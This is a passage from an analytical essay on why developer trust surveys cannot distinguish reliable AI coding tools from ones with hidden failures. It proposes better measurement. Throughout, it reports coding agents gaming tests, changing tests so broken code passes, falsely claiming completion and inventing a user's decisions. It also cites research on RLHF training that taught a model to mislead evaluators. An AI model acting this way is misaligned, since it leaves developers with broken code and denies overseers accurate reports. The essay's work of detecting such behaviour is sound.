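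Fear for one's job is a weaker explanation of the 2025 figures. Stack Overflow reported that concern about AI replacing jobs stayed at 15% in 2024 and 2025, while the unconcerned share rose from 58% to 64%. These figures probably describe people learning to code, since they appear in a passage about them. Reported trust in AI fell by almost 12 points in that group, so growing fear of job losses can't easily explain the drop. The mood may have changed since. A third of the people who answered Stack Overflow's 2026 question on job satisfaction were unhappy at work, and Cawley (2026), in *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout*, reported growing distrust of AI's effect on developers' jobs, though this is different from distrust of its code.

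Stack Overflow favors fading novelty as an explanation, arguing in its retrospective that early enthusiasm was giving way to a more practical view as learners came across wrong or confusing answers. Figures from the software company Atlassian could support this. According to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026), the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, and only 28% noticed much less friction in their work than before AI.

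Novelty rarely wears off that fast, so a change in the question or the respondents may explain part of Atlassian's drop. The drop also came after Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, and hours saved don't measure accuracy. Perhaps developers now take the savings for granted and compare today's tools with last year's instead of with working by hand. Fading novelty could also make people less forgiving of ordinary errors, so both explanations may apply.

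The evidence that distrust follows reward hacking is weak. A change in which respondents were counted probably accounts for much of the rise in distrust that Stack Overflow reported in 2025. Test gaming by agents could have produced the whole rise only if about four in five agent users distrusted AI. It could have caused some of the fall of one to five points in trust among AI users, but ordinary errors are more likely to be the main cause because developers encounter far more of them.

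## What can survey answers not tell apart?

Developers can judge an AI tool only by the failures they notice, so they may report as much trust in a tool whose failures are hard to spot as in a far more reliable one. Trust questions also combine several different complaints, though more specific questions and checks on the code itself could separate most of them.

### Two tools with the same reputation

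Suppose two developers each give 100 tasks to a different coding agent. Agent A makes ordinary errors in 20 tasks and never games the tests. Its user notices 90% of the errors. Agent B makes ordinary errors in only 12 tasks, and its user also notices 90% of them, but it games the tests in another 24. Its user notices only 30% of the gaming, because the tests pass.

| Per 100 tasks | Tool A | Tool B |
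|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors, noticed | 18 | 10.8 |
| Gamed tests, noticed | 0 | 7.2 |
| **All failures noticed** | **18** | **18** |
| Ordinary errors, unnoticed | 2 | 1.2 |
| Gamed tests, unnoticed | 0 | 16.8 |
| **All failures unnoticed** | **2** | **18** |
| Tasks done correctly | 80 | 64 |

Both developers notice trouble in 18 of 100 tasks, so they may well give the same answer about trust, even though Tool B's user has nine times as many hidden failures. If each discards the failures they notice and keeps everything else, both keep 82 results, so their reliance would also look the same in a log of accepted code.

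Test gaming can even raise trust, so high trust doesn't prove that a tool is free of it. If an update made Tool A game the tests in 10 of the 20 tasks it used to fail openly, it would still do only 80 tasks correctly. But its user would notice 9 of the 10 ordinary errors and 3 of the 10 gamed tests, or 12 failures instead of 18, and would probably report more trust. That trust should fall once the user discovers the hidden failures, but this may take months, and by then the user may not connect a customer's complaint with the tool.

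There is some experimental evidence for this effect. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a small coding model by rewarding programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. They chose this reward because people in a pilot study had mostly judged programs by writing two or three simple tests. Ten students then had ten minutes per program to decide whether it was correct, and they could run it. They approved the trained model's programs 14.3 percentage points more often than the original model's, although the trained model's programs were hardly more likely to be correct.

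The size of that effect is doubtful. Fluri, Chandna and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training had cut off about a third of the programming problems. It had also limited answer length, which may have encouraged dense code that is hard to check. When they corrected similar faults in the study's question-answering task and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas the original study had found no improvement. They did not rerun the programming task or the human judging, and they accept that training on human approval can reward misleading people.

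Records of real work suggest that many false reports go unchallenged. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 agents' reports on their own work, each from a different session, and found that 37% contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond what the record supported. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counted only problems that developers objected to. It found roughly 3,640 objections to inaccurate reports in 20,574 sessions, so at most 18% of sessions contained one. The two studies used partly different sessions and definitions, and some developers notice a false claim without objecting. The gap between these figures therefore can't measure how much goes unnoticed, but it is in the direction the example would predict.

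False reports also tend to make the work look better than it is. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents built other agents, nine reports conflicted with the records, and all nine were reports of completion. None of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure conflicted with the records.

### What a trust answer mixes together

In 2025, 87% of respondents to Stack Overflow's question about the challenges of agents agreed they were "concerned about the accuracy of the information provided by AI agents". Some may have been thinking of wrong code, and others of an agent that reported passing tests it had never run. More testing helps with wrong code, but catching false reports requires a separate record of what the agent did.

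Calling a false report deceptive also implies intent, which is hard to establish even from a full record. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the work to the wrong repository and reported "Done". This looks like a mistake. Transluce, an AI research organisation, analysed 8,600 sessions in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* and reports a case that is harder to excuse. An agent was supposed to ask a user about design choices, but its question tool was broken and returned 16 empty answers. The agent invented the user's choices and saved them as decisions for other agents to follow.

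Transluce told an AI model to judge the sessions by whether a reasonable user would be misled, not by whether the agent lied on purpose. Surveys could also avoid judging intent by asking what an agent reported and what turned out to be true.

Baltes and colleagues describe a debate among philosophers about whether people can trust current AI at all. Some argue that they can't, because something without consciousness can't betray anyone. A respondent who agrees might give a low or neutral answer when asked whether they trust a tool, however accurate it is.

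Stack Overflow also asks about trust in "AI tools" as a whole. In 2025, 8,323 people who used or developed agents listed the ready-made assistants they had tried. Of these, 81.7% had used ChatGPT and 67.9% GitHub Copilot, so at least about half had used both. Anyone who had used both could give only one answer on trust for two products, each of which has run on several models.

Products can differ greatly. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested 14 combinations of model and product on small coding projects. In six exchanges where the user insisted on something that the project's documentation contradicted, OpenAI's Codex went along every time without mentioning the contradiction, while Claude Code never did. The products run on different models, so this comparison doesn't show whether the model or the software around it was responsible. The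 study also ran 11 models inside the same product, which is a better way to isolate the model's effect.

A tool's behavior also depends on the prompt. A stricter instruction almost eliminated GPT-5's cheating on some *ImpossibleBench* problems, so two colleagues with the same tool could trust it to very different degrees because one writes clearer instructions.

A single bad experience can look like a steady problem in Stack Overflow's list of frustrations, which asks what people have ever encountered. The cost of an incident varies a lot. Yang and colleagues found that dealing with a false claim took a median of 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time, but at least 32 minutes in the worst tenth of cases. One of those cases takes about as long as six typical ones, and the developer may remember it much better. (These times leave out the pauses in which the user was reading or thinking, so the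 true cost is higher.)

Some people may also choose "highly distrust" because they dislike AI. About 6,500 people gave that answer in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, which put the trust question to non-users too. About 5,450 respondents neither used AI tools nor planned to. The published results don't show how many people were in both groups, or how many of them objected to AI's use of copyrighted code or its effect on jobs rather than its accuracy. They had no other way to express these objections in the trust question.

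When different people answer a survey question from one year to the next, it can look as if developers have changed their minds. For example, Stack Overflow reported a sharp fall in trust in 2025, when it began putting its trust question to developers who don't use AI tools as well as those who do.

### Asking about specific events

Survey questions about attitudes are easy to misread as questions about behaviour. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026*, 93% of respondents rated citing sources as at least somewhat important in AI answers. Stack Overflow presented this result as showing how users verify those answers, but people can value sources without opening them.

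Questions about recent events would leave less room for interpretation. A survey could ask whether, in the past month, an agent had deleted a test, written code just to pass the tests or falsely reported success. It could also ask how many tasks the respondent had given the agent and which tool and model they were using. Developers remember such events. The Decoder's *Study maps developer frustration over AI slop* describes posts about agents that changed tests so that broken code would pass, and about one that invented external services and then built fake versions of them to test against.

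These questions would distinguish the two tools in the example. If each developer completes 50 tasks a month, both notice nine failures, but Tool A's user reports no gamed tests and Tool B's user reports three or four. The true number for Tool B is 12, but its user can't report the ones they didn't notice.

Trends in the answers could mislead for the same reason. If a new version of Tool B prominently displayed every changed test, and its users noticed 60% of the gaming instead of 30%, they would report twice as many incidents even if the agent behaved the same. Asking users how they noticed the gaming would help, since the extra reports would come mainly from those who saw the new display.

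Survey questions need precise wording to separate expected test edits from tampering. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a test of four coding agents, found that they edited test files in 445 of 504 steps, which was expected because the task required new tests. A narrower check for tampering found no tests marked to be skipped and no case in which the agent's version passed while the original tests failed. The answer to the survey question "Did the agent change a test?" would still have been yes for 88% of these steps.

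People may also disagree about what counts as a false report. In the same study, one agent began its message by saying it had implemented both functions, then mentioned that its tests were failing because a package was missing. The study counted this as claiming too much, but a developer who read the whole message might not.

People often remember events as more recent than they were, which survey researchers call telescoping, so respondents asked about October may report a test that was deleted in August. Asking about a short period limits how much people forget, but it also leaves fewer events to count. Respondents may also not know which model they used, especially if the product chooses one automatically. A survey could ask them to copy the name from the settings screen, though some would probably not complete that step.

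### Asking the same people every year

Surveying a panel, meaning the same group of people each time, would show whether results changed because people changed their minds or because different people responded. It would also reveal changes that cancel out. If 400 out of 1,000 developers trust AI output in both of two years, they may be the same 400 people, or 150 may have lost trust while 150 others gained it. Separate samples would give 40% in either case. Researchers could also ask panel members who changed their minds what had happened between surveys.

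Repeated interviews help with telescoping as well. If a developer reported a deleted test in the previous interview, researchers can avoid counting it again.

The main weakness of a panel is that people drop out. If 70% of the members return each year, a panel of 1,000 shrinks to 343 after three years. Members who have given up on AI may be the first to lose interest in a survey about it, and those who remain would then be more trusting than developers in general. Taking the survey can also change how members behave, because someone who is asked about deleted tests every year may start looking for them. Researchers could detect this by asking a new group the same questions each year and comparing the answers.

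A panel survey, which questions the same developers each year, can't keep the tools constant either. A member who trusted Claude Code one year and not the next may have changed their standards, or may be judging a different model under the same name. Published studies that follow the same developers are small. Ten people from METR's first experiment returned for its second, and that research measured speed rather than trust in accuracy.

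### Linking answers to usage logs

If developers let researchers link their survey answers to logs of their work, researchers could see how many tasks each answer was based on and whether developers who say they distrust AI reject or correct more of its code. Much of the necessary data already exists. *SWE-chat* (2026) is a public collection of real coding sessions that includes the prompts, the agent's actions and who wrote each piece of code. About 60% of the agents' code survived into users' commits, and users pushed back in 45.7% of their turns. But pushback doesn't necessarily indicate distrust, because a developer may object when the code is wrong or when they have changed their mind about what they want.

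Logs also record reactions as they happen. Yang and colleagues used an AI model to label messages and checked the labels themselves. They found dissatisfaction in 40% of users' messages about a disputed claim, compared with 18% in other sessions. Linking these reactions to later survey answers would show how long the effect on trust lasts.

The most useful way to link survey answers to session records might be to ask developers about their own sessions. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in an agent's report with the record of its work. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims that human annotators had found, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. Researchers could use it to select true and false claims from a developer's recent sessions, then ask whether the developer believed each one when they read it. The share of false claims that developers had believed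 would estimate how often false claims go unnoticed, which no trust question can measure. Researchers would have to ask soon after the session, before hindsight changed the answers, and the estimate would miss any false claims that the detector couldn't find.

Logs have large gaps too. In Tang and colleagues' data, 44% of sessions did not identify the product or the model. The logs also omit cases where a developer fixed the code without mentioning the problem. Developers who agree to share their sessions are probably unusual, since most companies would not allow it.

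A changing mix of users can distort trends in logs as easily as in surveys. Tang and colleagues found that inaccurate reports made up a growing share of the problems developers raised between February 2025 and April 2026, even as problems became less frequent overall. But inaccurate reports made up a larger share of problems in command-line tools than in code editors, and command-line sessions were concentrated in the later months. Within each type of tool, the increase was too small to rule out chance.

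### Auditing merged code

To find failures that developers never noticed, researchers could take a random sample of merged changes (those added to the main version of the code) and have independent programmers check each one with new tests. They could then compare the results with the developers' stated trust. In the example, each developer kept 82 results, of which 2 were faulty with Tool A and 18 with Tool B. An audit of 100 kept changes from each tool should therefore find about 2 faulty ones from Tool A and 22 from Tool B, a difference too large to be chance.

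Detecting rare problems would require much larger samples. If 1% of merged changes contained gamed tests, an audit of 300 changes would have a 5% chance of finding none. The changes would also have to come from many developers, because one developer can skew the results. In Transluce's analysis, a single user accounted for almost half of the severe cases in which an agent weakened the checks on its work.

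Auditors need to agree in advance on what counts as a failure. Yang and colleagues found unfaithful claims in 37% of reports, while Transluce found severe overselling of success in only 1.8% of sessions from the same collection. Transluce's stricter definition, which required blatant misbehaviour or serious consequences, probably explains much of the gap. Both studies compared reports with session records rather than auditing merged code. Transluce noted that it couldn't always tell how much a skipped test mattered because it didn't have the full code.

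An audit of merged code would solve that problem, but the auditors could still overlook the same well-disguised gaming that the developer missed, or approve working code that does something nobody asked for. Giving them the original request and the earlier version of the tests would help. An audit also takes much longer than a questionnaire, since carefully checking one change might take an hour and answering a question about trust takes a few seconds.
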